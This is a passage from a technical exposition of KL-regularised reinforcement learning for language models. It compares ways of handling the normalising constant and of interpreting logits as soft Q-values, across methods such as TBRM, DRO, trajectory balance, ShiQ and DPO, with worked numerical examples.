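The trained model's penalised score falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π_θ‖π*). The shortfall is therefore at most 2β times the larger of the two average residuals, ignoring their signs. Yuan and colleagues prove this bound for general decision problems. For text, the derivation above bounds the KL divergence in both directions, so small average residuals also guarantee accurate sampling.

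Training, however, controls the average of f² over the data, which come from some policy μ. The guarantee requires averages under π_θ and π*. The standard way to convert one into the other uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(E_π[f])² ≤ E_μ[(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))²] · E_μ[f²].

The first factor on the right seems to make long sequences a problem. Suppose that at every step μ picks one of two tokens with equal probability, while π picks them with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The factor is 1.01 for one token and 1.01^1000, about 21,000, for a thousand. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it is about 10⁶⁴ for a thousand tokens. Squaring each step's residual separately avoids the product over tokens, because each squared residual only requires the data to cover the states and actions at its own step. Yuan and colleagues suspect that nobody had studied such a simple loss because people feared this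 exponential factor.

### The change-of-trajectory-measure lemma

The way around the product comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, who asked whether a learner needs feedback on each step of a solution or only on the outcome. They prove that, with good coverage, outcome feedback requires more data only by a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. Their central lemma limits how much larger the squared sum of a quantity along a path can be under a new policy than under the data. Yuan and colleagues tightened the version that TBRM requires and shortened its proof. For any function g of the state and action, over H steps,

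(E_π[Σ_h g(s_h,a_h)])² ≤ (1 + Σ_h χ²_h) · E_μ[(Σ_h g(s_h,a_h))²].

Here χ²_h measures the mismatch between π and μ in how often they visit each state and action at step h. It is the squared ratio of π's visit frequency to μ's, averaged under μ, minus 1. These mismatches now add up across steps instead of multiplying.

Large errors of opposite sign could cancel in the data but not under π. To handle this, the proof tracks a forecast of the sum, defined at each state as the sum so far plus the expected remainder under μ. Under μ, each step changes the forecast by an amount that averages zero given everything that happened before, so changes at different steps are uncorrelated. The average squared sum therefore equals the average squared initial forecast plus the average squared change at each step. If the average squared sum is small, every one of these terms must be small. Converting the bound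 on each step's change from μ to π then involves only that step's χ²_h, and a final use of Cauchy–Schwarz combines the resulting bounds.

Jia and colleagues explain this more intuitively. If many paths pass through the same state and all have small totals, the sums before that state must be nearly equal across paths, and so must the sums after it. A new policy that recombines beginnings and endings from these paths therefore also gets a small total.

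The benefit can be very large when the state does not retain the history. If the state in the example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 records only the number of steps so far, every χ²_h is 0.01. For 1,000 steps, the factor is then 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11 instead of 21,000.

A language model's state contains every token so far, and only one path leads to it, so parts of different sequences can't be recombined to reach it. The frequency of a state and action at step h is the probability of an entire text of h tokens, and χ²_h is 1.01^h − 1. Adding these up over 1,000 tokens gives a factor of about 2.1 million, which is worse than the 21,000 from applying Cauchy–Schwarz directly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They write that when actions are tokens, coverage of states and actions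 essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. The same follows for TBRM from the definitions. TBRM depends only on per-step coverage, as Yuan and colleagues say, but for text that is no easier to achieve than coverage of whole responses.

Data can sometimes cover whole responses adequately because the KL penalty keeps the target near the reference model. If the data come from the reference model and 1% of its answers are correct, the first factor in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is about 99 for π* at β = 0.1, regardless of answer length. For small β, this factor is roughly one divided by the success rate. Covering π_θ as well is harder, because a trained model may favour texts that never appeared in the data, where training has not kept its residuals small. Fresh samples from π_θ solve that problem but may miss parts of π*.

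### The guarantee and its assumptions

Yuan and colleagues combine these steps into a bound on the shortfall. With high probability, and up to constants and logarithms,

J(π*) − J(π_θ) ≤ √(H · C · (β² ε + H² d/n)).

H is the number of tokens, d the number of parameters and n the number of responses. ε is the amount by which the training loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. The coverage coefficient C is 1 plus the largest χ²_h over all steps and all policies that the network can represent. If the network can assign nearly all its probability to a given text, C is extremely large unless the data contain that text fairly often.

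The theorem also assumes *realisability*, meaning that some setting of the parameters makes the logits equal the optimal soft Q-values in every state. This is more than the loss requires, since a model with the right policy and the right value for the prompt already has a loss of zero. Yuan and colleagues note that the condition can hold approximately. The theorem further assumes that the logits and the reference log-probabilities are bounded, and that the responses are drawn independently from a fixed data distribution, though in the experiments the distribution changed as the model learned.

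The bound describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it doesn't explain why a particular run works. In one run, Yuan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 97,000 responses of up to 2,048 tokens, with rewards that only marked answers as right or wrong. The right-hand side of the bound for that run is above 20 million, even with perfect coverage and perfect optimisation. Bounds that count parameters are usually far too loose for large networks, so this large value isn't evidence against the method.

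Finally, the token has to determine the next state, because when next states are random, generally no set of values fits every path. Nachum and colleagues point out that squaring single samples then gives a biased estimate, because outcomes should be averaged before squaring. Suppose that a user's reply is equally likely to make a task trivial, with a reward of 1 whatever the model does, or hopeless, with a reward of 0. The model then picks one of two tokens that don't affect the reward, and β is 0.1. The reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and so does the optimal policy. But on data from the reference model, the policy with the lowest whole-sequence loss gives one token a probability of 99.9% in the hopeless case. The value before the reply can't match both rewards, and an extreme log-ratio on the other token offsets part of the mismatch.

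## Ways to handle the normalising constant

The whole-sequence loss squares V(x) − R(x,y) + βℓ(y), where ℓ(y) is log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the complete response. The soft value of the prompt, V(x) = β log Z(x), is the only term that can't be computed from that response alone. TBRM calculates it from the model's logits, and other methods use one of four alternatives.

| Approach | What replaces V(x) | Responses needed per prompt | Bias |
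|---|---|---|---|
| Learn it | the output of a trained network | one, if the network generalises across prompts | none once the network is accurate |
| Estimate it | β times the log of the average exp(R/β) | more than 1/p, where p is the success rate | too low on average in small groups |
| Use the mean reward | the average R | a few | too low whenever rewards vary |
| Cancel it | nothing | at least two | none |

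### What an error in V does

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, work out the effect of a wrong value. Suppose training fixes the value at V̂(x) and minimises the loss over all policies, using responses from some source μ. The best policy then satisfies

β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = R(x,y) − V̂(x) − c(x) π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

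where c(x) is the average of R − βℓ over the data, minus V̂(x). The last term is there because probabilities must add up to one. If V̂ is too low, the log-ratios that would bring the loss to zero add up to a total probability above one, so c is positive and the policy falls short of them. It falls short most on the responses it favours most relative to the data.

If π equals μ, the last term is the same for every response, so normalisation removes the error. When the responses come from the current policy, a wrong V̂ adds noise to the gradient but no bias, because V̂ multiplies the average of ∇log π, which is zero. With stored responses from another source, that average is generally not zero. An accurate V therefore matters most when training reuses old data, which is also where the consistency loss has its main advantage over policy gradients.

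### A separate value network

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), from Richemond and colleagues, trains one network for the policy and another for V(x) on the same squared loss. They designed it for stored user feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a single response. They prove that, with unlimited data, only π* and the true V bring the loss to zero, provided that μ can produce exactly the responses that π_ref can. But with only one stored response per prompt, the value network could memorise the rewards, as with TBRM. The experiments don't fully test that case, because a prompt could come with several rated responses.

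Richemond and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on rated responses, at β = 1 with rewards scaled to a variance of 1. Another language model, used as a judge, preferred DRO's answers to those of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) in 63.4% of comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. KTO also learns from individually rated responses but, according to Richemond and colleagues, assumes the same normalising constant for every prompt in a batch. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant.

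In shorter runs on the smaller model, DRO beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons, but in only 72.1% when all prompts in a batch shared one value. It won only 55.5% when one network supplied both the policy and the values.

That last result seems to conflict with TBRM, which also gets V from the policy's logits and reportedly works well. The results probably differ because TBRM's experiments drew new responses at every step, so errors in V mostly added noise, whereas with DRO's stored responses they cause bias. The models and tasks were also very different.

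### Trajectory balance

The same loss can also be derived from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object y with probability proportional to a given positive weight w(y). The original application was designing molecules. In the GFlowNet literature, w is called the reward, but here it corresponds to π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β).

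The name comes from picturing the weights as water. The total weight, Z, enters at the starting state and divides at each choice, and an amount w(y) arrives at each finished object y. In the two-token example, a flow of 4 splits into 2 through a and 2 through b, and the flow through b then splits into 1.75 for ba and 0.25 for bb. Choosing each branch with probability proportional to its flow gives ba a probability of 2/4 × 1.75/2 = 0.4375, as before.

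The *trajectory balance* loss trains a forward policy P_F, which adds parts, together with an estimate of Z. It also uses a backward policy P_B, which gives the probability that each part was the last one added. For one path to a finished object, the loss is

(log Z_θ + Σ log P_F − log w(y) − Σ log P_B)².

| Term in the loss | Its value for text | Counterpart in the soft Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|
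| log Z_θ | a prediction for each prompt | V(x)/β |
| Σ log P_F | log π_θ(y|x) | the policy's log-probability |
| log w(y) | log π_ref(y|x) + R(x,y)/β | the reference model's log-probability and the reward |
| Σ log P_B | 0 | none |

The backward term vanishes because an unfinished text has only one possible predecessor, the same text without its last token. What remains is

(log Z_θ + log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − R(x,y)/β)²,

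which is the whole-sequence soft Bellman residual, squared and divided by β².

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) extends the correspondence to objects that can be built in several orders. Earlier work had concluded that it fails there, because maximising the entropy objective oversamples objects with many construction paths. A molecule whose five parts can be added in any order has 120 paths, so it would appear 120 times as often as an equally weighted molecule with only one. Tiapkin and colleagues correct this by adding log P_B to the reward at each step. They prove that the optimal entropy-regularised policy is then the GFlowNet's forward policy, and that the soft value of each state is the logarithm of its flow. In the notation used here, the log-flow through an unfinished text is V(s)/β plus the text's log-probability under the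 reference model.

They also show that training on this loss with fresh samples amounts to a policy gradient, much as with TBRM, and that the learned log Z only reduces noise.

Unlike the robot experiments with soft Q-learning, those by Tiapkin and colleagues tested sampling accuracy directly. On grids small enough to compute Z exactly, they measured the distance between the samples and the target distribution. They tested Munchausen DQN, a form of soft Q-learning that adds part of the policy's log-probability to each bootstrapped target. With a fixed backward policy, it approached the target distribution faster than trajectory balance and two other GFlowNet losses, though one of those losses did better in some cases when it also learned the backward policy. On a molecule task with about 10¹⁶ states, Munchausen DQN's probabilities matched the target distribution more closely than trajectory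 balance's did. Bootstrapping can therefore produce accurate samplers, at least for sequences much shorter than a typical text.

### GFlowNets for language models

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) uses GFlowNet training to sample hidden chains of reasoning from their posterior distribution, given a question and its answer. The language model is the prior, and the probability of the answer after each chain is the likelihood. In the notation used here, R is the logarithm of that likelihood and β is 1.

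With a six-billion-parameter model and 10 labelled examples, the method beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at classifying sentences as subjective or objective. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, the paper reports a 63% advantage over both supervised fine-tuning and PPO. Varied samples are especially useful here because the method can combine the answers from several chains. Both tasks used very little training data, so the results provide little evidence about large-scale training on rewards.

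*FlowRL* (2025) applies trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning. The normalising constant Z differs from prompt to prompt, so the method trains an extra network to predict it. *FlowRL* presents the squared trajectory balance loss as a stable substitute for minimising the KL divergence directly.

*GFlowRL* (2026) disputes FlowRL's stability, reporting that it runs into trouble in the settings that matter for modern training, and attributes this to the learned Z. Removing the network that predicts Z keeps the gradients at about the same size as GRPO's and saves memory. The explanation is plausible. At β = 0.1 and a success rate of 20%, log Z is about 8.4, so a network that starts by predicting 0 shifts the residual of every response to that prompt by 8.4. On fresh samples, the effect of this shift averages out over many responses, but in a small batch it can overwhelm the differences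 between good and bad responses.

*GFlowRL* also says that this family of methods covers all high-reward lines of reasoning, but a policy that matched the target exactly would still sample any two lines with equal reward in the same ratio as the reference model does.

### Estimating Z from a group

Z(x) is the reference model's average of exp(R/β), so the obvious way to estimate it is to average exp(R/β) over a group of sampled responses. Like uniform sampling of robot actions, this often misses the rare successes that dominate the average when the sample is small. If 1% of responses are correct and β is 0.1, V is 0.54. A group of 16 responses contains no correct response 85% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. If the group contains one correct response, the estimate is 0.72.

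In the second case, the loss lowers the probability of each wrong response by a factor of about 1,400 instead of the correct 221. Xu and colleagues find that this estimate is reliable only with more than roughly 1/p samples, which is 100 here. Their training runs with it were highly unstable and sometimes collapsed, even at much higher temperatures than they used for the alternative they studied.

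### Using the mean reward

That alternative, which Xu and colleagues trace to the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models, replaces V with the mean reward R̄. The training procedure is *policy mirror descent*. In each round the current model π_t becomes the reference model and generates the responses, and the new model minimises the average of

(log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − (R(x,y) − R̄(x))/β)².

In the two-token example, where β is 1, the mean is 1.18 and V is 1.39. The gap can be much larger at low temperatures. With a success rate of 20% and β = 0.1, the mean is 0.20 and V is 0.84.

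The result of Richemond and colleagues gives the policy that minimises this loss. The data come from π_t, which is also the reference model, so with ρ = π/π_t,

β log ρ = R − R̄ − cρ,

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. Xu and colleagues derive the same policy independently. In the two-token example, c is about 0.17, and the probabilities of aa, ab, ba and bb are 0.259, 0.259, 0.409 and 0.073. The exact ones are 0.25, 0.25, 0.4375 and 0.0625, so the approximation does little harm.

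At low temperatures and low success rates it makes a large difference.

| Success rate before the round (β = 0.1) | After an exact update | After a mean-reward update |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.98% | 91% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |

Xu and colleagues prove that the mean-reward policy exactly solves a different problem, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_t, minus c/2 times the average of (ρ − 1)² under π_t. This average is the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. With right-or-wrong rewards, c approaches p(1 − p) as β approaches zero, so the χ² penalty remains when the KL penalty has almost disappeared.

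Smaller updates help when groups are small. In the group of 16 with one correct response, the mean reward is 0.0625, so the loss lowers each wrong response to about 54% of its old probability, compared with less than a thousandth when Z is estimated from the group. Training is slower in theory but much less sensitive to which responses were sampled. It also speeds up as the model improves, and a second round would take the model in the table from 26% to about 95%.

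Xu and colleagues tested the method on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 19.6% with the mean-reward loss and 13.8% with GRPO when both made 16 updates from each batch of responses. A policy gradient that used fresh responses for every update reached 18.5%, but it took about 4.6 times as long per token. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% with the mean-reward loss and 32.2% with GRPO. GSPO, a GRPO variant designed for greater stability, reached 43.96% on the larger model, so GRPO's weakness with reused data accounts for much of that gap.

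Updating the reference model every round also changes the distribution the model samples from. After k exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(kR/β), where π₀ is the original model. A hundred rounds at β = 0.1 therefore give the same distribution as one round at β = 0.001. A developer who wants samples at a chosen temperature has to keep the reference model fixed or account for the number of rounds. With the mean-reward loss, accounting for the number of rounds isn't enough, because each round also distorts the target.

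### Cancelling the constant

V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when a loss compares two of them. Let g(y) = R(x,y) − βℓ(y), the reward minus the response's own share of the penalty. Under the optimal policy, g(y) equals V(x) for every response. Richemond and colleagues show in an appendix that choosing the best V for the current policy turns the DRO loss into half the variance of g. For two independent responses, the variance is

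½ E[(g(y₁) − g(y₂))²],

which contains no V. If this is zero for all pairs of responses, g is constant and the policy must be π*. Two responses per prompt give an unbiased estimate, and a group of eight provides 28 pairs.

Contrastive Policy Gradient uses the pairwise form of this idea, and AGRO (Tang et al., 2025) uses the variance form. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes the variance form as an alternative to learning Z in trajectory balance. IPO replaces the reward difference in the pairwise form with a record of which response a person preferred. Z also cancels in Direct Preference Optimization, because its model of human preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards.

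The variance form subtracts the group's average of g. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, this average is the mean reward, so the variance form and the mean-reward approximation subtract the same value. As the policy improves, the average of g moves towards V. In the two-token example it rises from 1.18 to 1.39, while the mean-reward loss keeps subtracting 1.18. Updating the average removes the bias without extra samples, but it also removes the χ² penalty that made the mean-reward method conservative.

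All the responses in a comparison have to answer the same prompt. For data with one response per prompt, Richemond and colleagues computed the variance across a batch of different prompts. This treats differences between the prompts' soft values as errors in the policy. The resulting model could beat the starting model but did worse than the version with a value network.

Comparisons also provide no information about reward when every response in the group earns the same reward. With a 1% success rate, that happens in about 98% of pairs and 85% of groups of 16. A learned V can still help. If the network has learned from similar prompts that V should be 0.54, a group of wrong answers falls short of the prediction, and the loss lowers the probability of all of them. A value network is therefore more attractive for hard problems and small groups, provided its predictions are accurate.

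### Cancelling it for unfinished texts

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, apply the cancellation to partial responses, so that training can credit particular steps. Their method, GN-IVO, relies on path consistency from the prompt x to an unfinished text s. Under the optimal policy, the ratio ρ(s) = π(s|x)/π_ref(s|x) equals exp(V(s)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the same for all responses to x.

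Training draws K responses from the reference model, cuts all of them at the same randomly chosen point and minimises

−Σ_i exp(R_i/β) log(ρ(s_i)/Σ_j ρ(s_j)),

where s_i is the part of response i before the cut and R_i is the reward of the whole response. Z cancels in the fraction. Choi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, this recovers the soft values up to a constant for any group of two or more. The responses have to come from the reference model, because V(s) is an average over its continuations. GN-IVO therefore can't use arbitrary stored data as the pairwise loss can. It also replaces the reference model with the current one after each round, so its effective temperature keeps falling.

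For stability, Choi and colleagues' implementation departs from the theorem by dividing each weight exp(R_i/β) by the sum of the weights in its group, which introduces a bias for unfinished texts. In the two-token example, suppose the groups have two responses, cut after the first letter. When one response starts with a and the other with b, the exponentiated reward is 4 for a and either 7 or 1 for b, equally often. The normalised weight of b is then 7/11 or 1/5, which averages 0.418. Minimising this loss would therefore make b the first letter 41.8% of the time instead of 50%. For complete responses the normalised loss still has the right optimum, so minimising the loss at different cuts leads to different policies. The bias shrinks as the groups get larger.

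### Small groups remain a problem

A developer can also choose a target whose normalising constant is known in advance. Zhou and colleagues use the bounded target π_t(y|x)(1 + δA(x,y)), where δ is between 0 and 1 and A is the reward rescaled to lie between −1 and 1 and average zero under π_t. The probabilities therefore sum to one automatically, but the target is no longer the reward-weighted distribution.

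Their measurements suggest that the constant is only part of the difficulty with small groups. For 128 maths prompts and three base models, they calculated an update from 16 responses per prompt and measured how well the resulting changes in log-probability aligned with the changes needed to reach the reward-weighted distribution at β = 1. On 48 other responses to the same prompts, the alignment was only about 11% of its value on the original 16, though still well above chance. Most of the update's apparent progress was specific to the sampled responses, and knowing Z exactly would not fix that.

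## Reading a language model's logits as Q-values

TBRM avoids a second network by calculating the prompt's soft value from the model's logits. This treats the logits as Q-values, although pretraining on text did not involve reward. The model's final layer makes this interpretation natural, but it leaves one number undetermined in every state.

### What the softmax leaves open

A language model gives each token a in state s a logit z(s,a), and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

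π(a|s) = exp(z(s,a) − v(s)), where v(s) = log Σ_a exp z(s,a).

As in TBRM, setting z(s,a) = Q(s,a)/β + log π_ref(a|s) makes the softmax equal to the Boltzmann policy and v(s) equal to V(s)/β. Guo and colleagues, who use the entropy objective, could therefore reinterpret the logits as Q-values without changing the network.

As with Q-values, adding a constant to all the logits in a state does not change the policy. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 102 and 101. But the log-sum rises from 2.31 to 102.31. At β = 0.1, the soft value rises from 0.23 to 10.23, which is impossible if no response earns more than 1.

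Pretraining does not determine this constant. It raises the log-probability of the token that came next, which pushes that token's logit up by 1 − π(a|s) and every other logit down by its own token's probability. These changes sum to zero, so pretraining determines the differences between logits, while their overall level is a by-product of parameters that all the logits share. The level does not affect text generation, but it matters for soft Q-learning because the soft Bellman equation compares a logit in one state with the log-sum-exp of the logits in the next.

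### The derivation of ShiQ

Clavier and colleagues start from the soft Bellman equation with the reference model kept separate. They then change the equation in three steps, none of which alters the optimal policy.

Using pretrained logits directly as Q-values in the original equation would count the reference model twice. The policy would be proportional to π_ref exp(z/β), and therefore to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, a 60–40 choice between two tokens would become 99–1 before any training. Generating text would also require running both models, and users would have to adjust common decoding settings.

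The first step absorbs the reference model into the logits, as TBRM does:

β z(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + β v(s'),

where v(s') is zero once the text is complete. Ordinary softmax sampling from the right logits now gives the optimal policy, and training can start from the pretrained logits, which give the reference model's own probabilities.

The starting policy is now right, but the starting values are not. Suppose β is 1, every response has zero reward, and the reference model always picks between two tokens with equal probability. The policy is already optimal because there is no reward to gain by departing from the reference model. Suppose also that its logits are (0, 0) in the first state and (3, 3) in the next, so the log-sums are 0.69 and 3.69. For the first token, the right-hand side exceeds the left by −0.69 + 3.69 − 0 = 3. For the last token, the difference is −0.69 − 3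 = −3.69. A loss that squares these differences is far from zero even though the policy needs no change.

Training could in principle correct the levels without changing the policy, but ordinary gradient steps change both. Suppose the reference probabilities of the two tokens in some state are 0.9 and 0.1, and both logits are too low by 3. If training adjusts each logit separately in small steps towards a fixed target, the common token's logit at first rises nine times as fast, because that token appears nine times as often in the data. Its probability climbs from 0.90 to almost 0.99 before the rare token's logit catches up and brings it back to 0.90. Clavier and colleagues likewise warn that updates that only need to supply the missing values are likely to increase the divergence from the reference model along the way.

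Their second step removes the mismatch with *reward shaping*, a technique that adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, for any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end. Over a complete response, the additions cancel except for −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt, so the optimal policy stays the same. Choosing Φ(s) = −β v_ref(s), where v_ref is the log-sum of the reference model's logits z_ref, gives

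β[z(s,a) − z_ref(s,a)] = r(s,a) + β[v(s') − v_ref(s')].

At the start of training, z equals z_ref and v equals v_ref, so both brackets are zero. With zero reward, both residuals in the example are also zero, as they would be for any pretrained model. The shift has the same effect as subtracting v_ref(s) from every logit in each state s, which turns the initial logits into log-probabilities. Every initial soft value is then zero, which is correct when the reward is zero.

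The shift corrects for an arbitrary constant in the model but not in the reward. If every response earns 0.3 and β is 0.1, the reference model is again optimal, but every logit has to rise by 3 and the policy can drift as just described. Subtracting a typical reward from all rewards before training would reduce this effect.

The third step applies path consistency. With ℓ_k again standing for the log-ratio of token k, replacing each logit by log π + v and adding up the equations from step t to the end gives

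β[v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] = Σ_{k≥t} (r_k − βℓ_k).

The ShiQ loss squares the difference between the two sides for every starting position in a response. Like the other path-consistency losses, it works with a single final reward and with stored responses. Training requires the reference model's logits, but generation uses only the trained model.

At the prompt, the left-hand side is V(x), so β log Z(x) equals β times the difference between two sums over the vocabulary. Clavier and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the earlier conclusion that nobody can compute Z, because the vocabulary sums equal the intractable quantity only when the logits are optimal, and finding those logits is the difficult part.

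They also consider a version that squares only the mismatch at the prompt, which is the TBRM loss with the shift added. They prove that its minimisers have the right policy, but not that the logits are unique. The two-token example with 5 added to both logits after b shows that the logits are not unique. Squaring the mismatch at every position makes the model learn the levels too, so subtracting v_ref from v in a well-trained ShiQ model gives the value of an unfinished text.

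### A likely reason why fine-tuning was hard

Guo and colleagues trained their text generators mostly from scratch. They report that fine-tuning a pretrained model with soft Q-learning was harder in preliminary experiments, and they hypothesize that the pretraining and soft Q-learning objectives do not match. The arbitrary levels of pretrained logits are one such mismatch.

Their loss also makes wrong levels hard to correct. Its gradient passes only through the log-probability of the observed token, so the gradients for a state's logits sum to zero, as in pretraining, and the level changes only indirectly, through shared parameters. With zero reward and the logits from the example, the one-step loss trains the log-probability of the first token toward 3.69 − 0.69 = 3. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so each update would make the observed first token more likely, even if it was a bad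 choice.

A second mismatch, separate from the levels, is that Guo and colleagues' objective rewards entropy but contains no reference model. With zero reward and a fixed length, the optimum is a uniform distribution over all texts, so training would gradually erase what the model learned in pretraining unless the reward restored it. In one of their experiments the reward partly did, because it included the log-likelihood of the text under GPT-2, a pretrained language model, which plays the role of log π_ref. Fixing the levels alone would therefore not have solved the whole problem, and Guo and colleagues did not test the possible causes separately. Clavier and colleagues did test the shift on its own, and found that ShiQ, which includes the reference model, did worse without the shift.

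### New outputs for the values

A developer can also leave the logits alone and add a *value head*, a small output layer that predicts values. *Q-SFT* (2024) describes this as the usual remedy, because learning values differs greatly from predicting the next token. The new layer starts with random weights, so it has to learn values from scratch.

*Q-SFT* adds no new layers. According to Clavier and colleagues, it uses the softmax probabilities as Q-values, which removes the free constant. But because the probabilities in a state add up to one, two tokens that both guarantee success cannot both have Q-values close to 1. Clavier and colleagues add that the method does not guarantee the optimal policy even under ideal conditions. They also discuss B-Coder, a method for writing programs, whose developers had likewise noticed that pretrained logits are a poor starting point for Q-values. B-Coder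 measures each logit relative to the highest one in its state and sets the overall level using a value head and an additional value network, which its developers train beforehand.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (KLQ) makes fuller use of the relation between policies and Q-values. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, start from the Boltzmann policy solved for Q, as Schulman and colleagues did:

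Q_θ(s,a) = β log(π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V_θ(s),

where the language model supplies π_θ and a value head supplies V_θ. For any parameters, π_θ is then the Boltzmann policy of these Q-values, and V_θ(s) is their soft value. The level of the logits no longer matters, because V_θ replaces it. Training fits only the Q-values, and the policy changes with them.

The definition does not connect one state's value with the next, so KLQ still has to learn that connection from data. It uses *λ-returns*, which blend targets that look different numbers of steps ahead. With λ = 0, the target looks one step ahead, as in bootstrapping. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the error becomes the multi-step path-consistency mismatch. For smaller λ, the random initial values distort learning even when the reward is zero, because a token that happens to lead to a state with a higher V_θ looks better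 than the others. A newly initialized critic causes the same problem in PPO.

Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ matches a modified form of PPO if each round of training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The modified PPO replaces clipping with a penalty on divergence from the previous round's policy, weighted by β(1 − α)/α. Here α is how far each Q-value moves from its old estimate to its new target, as a fraction of the gap. At α = 0.5, this penalty has the same weight as the one for diverging from the reference model. Their experiments use α = 1, so the equivalent PPO has no penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

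### Values from log-ratios

Adding the same constant to every logit at a given step leaves the log-probabilities unchanged, so several methods build their values from the log-ratios ℓ_t alone. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this implicitly. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO token by token, whereas the original derivation treated a whole response as one action.

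They first prove that, for a given reference model and β, every reward function over tokens has exactly one optimal soft Q-function and every Q-function belongs to exactly one reward. Working backwards from the end of the text gives the Q-function. The other direction only requires solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward:

r(s,a) = β[z(s,a) − log π_ref(a|s) − v(s')].

Any set of logits produces some reward in this way, and Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The result is correct, but we learn little from it about a model that has had no reward training. In the example with logits of (0, 0) and (3, 3), the formula gives a reward of −3 for the first token and 3.69 for the last, which are the earlier residuals with their signs reversed. Every response gets the same total of 0.69, so this reward does not favor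 any response over another and depends only on the arbitrary levels of the logits.

Preference training ties the log-ratios to reward. By path consistency, a response's total reward is V(x) + βΣℓ_t. DPO models the probability that a person prefers one response to another as a logistic function of the difference in total reward. V(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The loss therefore depends on the policy but doesn't change if a constant is added to every logit at a given step.

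At the optimum, βℓ_t is also the advantage of the token at step t, the amount by which choosing it improves on the soft value of the state. For the string ba in the two-token example, the log-ratio is 0 for b and 0.560 for a, so the second letter gets all the credit. Obtaining these numbers requires no token-level labels, but the DPO loss depends only on their sum over each response. With few comparisons, how a model divides that sum among the tokens therefore depends largely on how the network generalises.

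Preference data determine the advantages, but not how the reward was originally spread over the tokens or how high V(x) is. This is because adding Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at each step changes neither the preferences between responses to a prompt nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only in this way as equivalent.

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, obtain absolute values by estimating V(x) separately and adding the log-ratios to it:

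Q_θ(s_t,a_t) = V̂(x) + β(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t).

Cohen and colleagues assume that only the finished response earns a reward. Their definition of Q_θ then satisfies the soft Bellman equation before the last token, whatever the network's parameters. The soft value of the next state s is Q_θ(s_t,a_t) plus β times the logarithm of Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). This sum simplifies to Σ_a π_θ(a|s), which is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the soft value equals Q_θ(s_t,a_t), as the equation requires. Path consistency within the response also holds automatically. Training only has to make the last Q-value equal to the reward. They prove that if the two are equal for every response, all the earlier Q-values are correct too.

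The values are automatically consistent, but they may not be accurate. In an untrained model, every log-ratio is zero, so every unfinished text has the same value, V̂(x). These values satisfy the soft Bellman equation at every token before the last, but they contain no information about which tokens are good.

For the same reason, squaring the error at every position adds no information. Cohen and colleagues tried this with targets that subtract the later log-ratios from the reward, which makes the error at every position equal to the final one. Squaring them all only gives early tokens more weight, because each Q-value contains the log-ratios of all the tokens up to that point. In a 500-token response, the first token's gradient counts 500 times and the last token's once. ShiQ's errors differ between positions because it takes each state's value from trainable levels.

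The weak point of Soft Policy Optimization is V̂(x), its estimate of the soft value. Cohen and colleagues calculate it before training from 800 reference-model responses per prompt, with a reward of 0 for a correct program and −1 for a wrong one. Their β is about 0.087, which makes exp(−1/β) equal to 1/100,000. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts. The soft value is then −0.66, but about two thirds of the time, none of the 800 responses is correct and the estimate is −1. To bring the error to zero with that estimate, training would have to multiply the probability of each correct program by 100,000 instead of about 2,000 and leave the probabilities of wrong programs unchanged. No policy can do this, because the probabilities would add up to about 51. Updating the reference model would also require new estimates of V(x), so Cohen and colleagues kept the model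 fixed.

### A value that leaves out later penalties

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, also build values from log-ratios, but they define the value of a state as the expected reward, without subtracting later KL penalties. If the policy is the Boltzmann policy of these values, the relation between neighbouring states becomes

βℓ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) + β KL_t,

where KL_t is the divergence from the reference model in state s_t. VIMPO starts with the mean reward of a group of responses to the prompt. At each token it adds βℓ_t − βKL_t and subtracts any reward, and training pushes the value after the last token towards zero. If all rewards are zero, the reference model already satisfies this condition.

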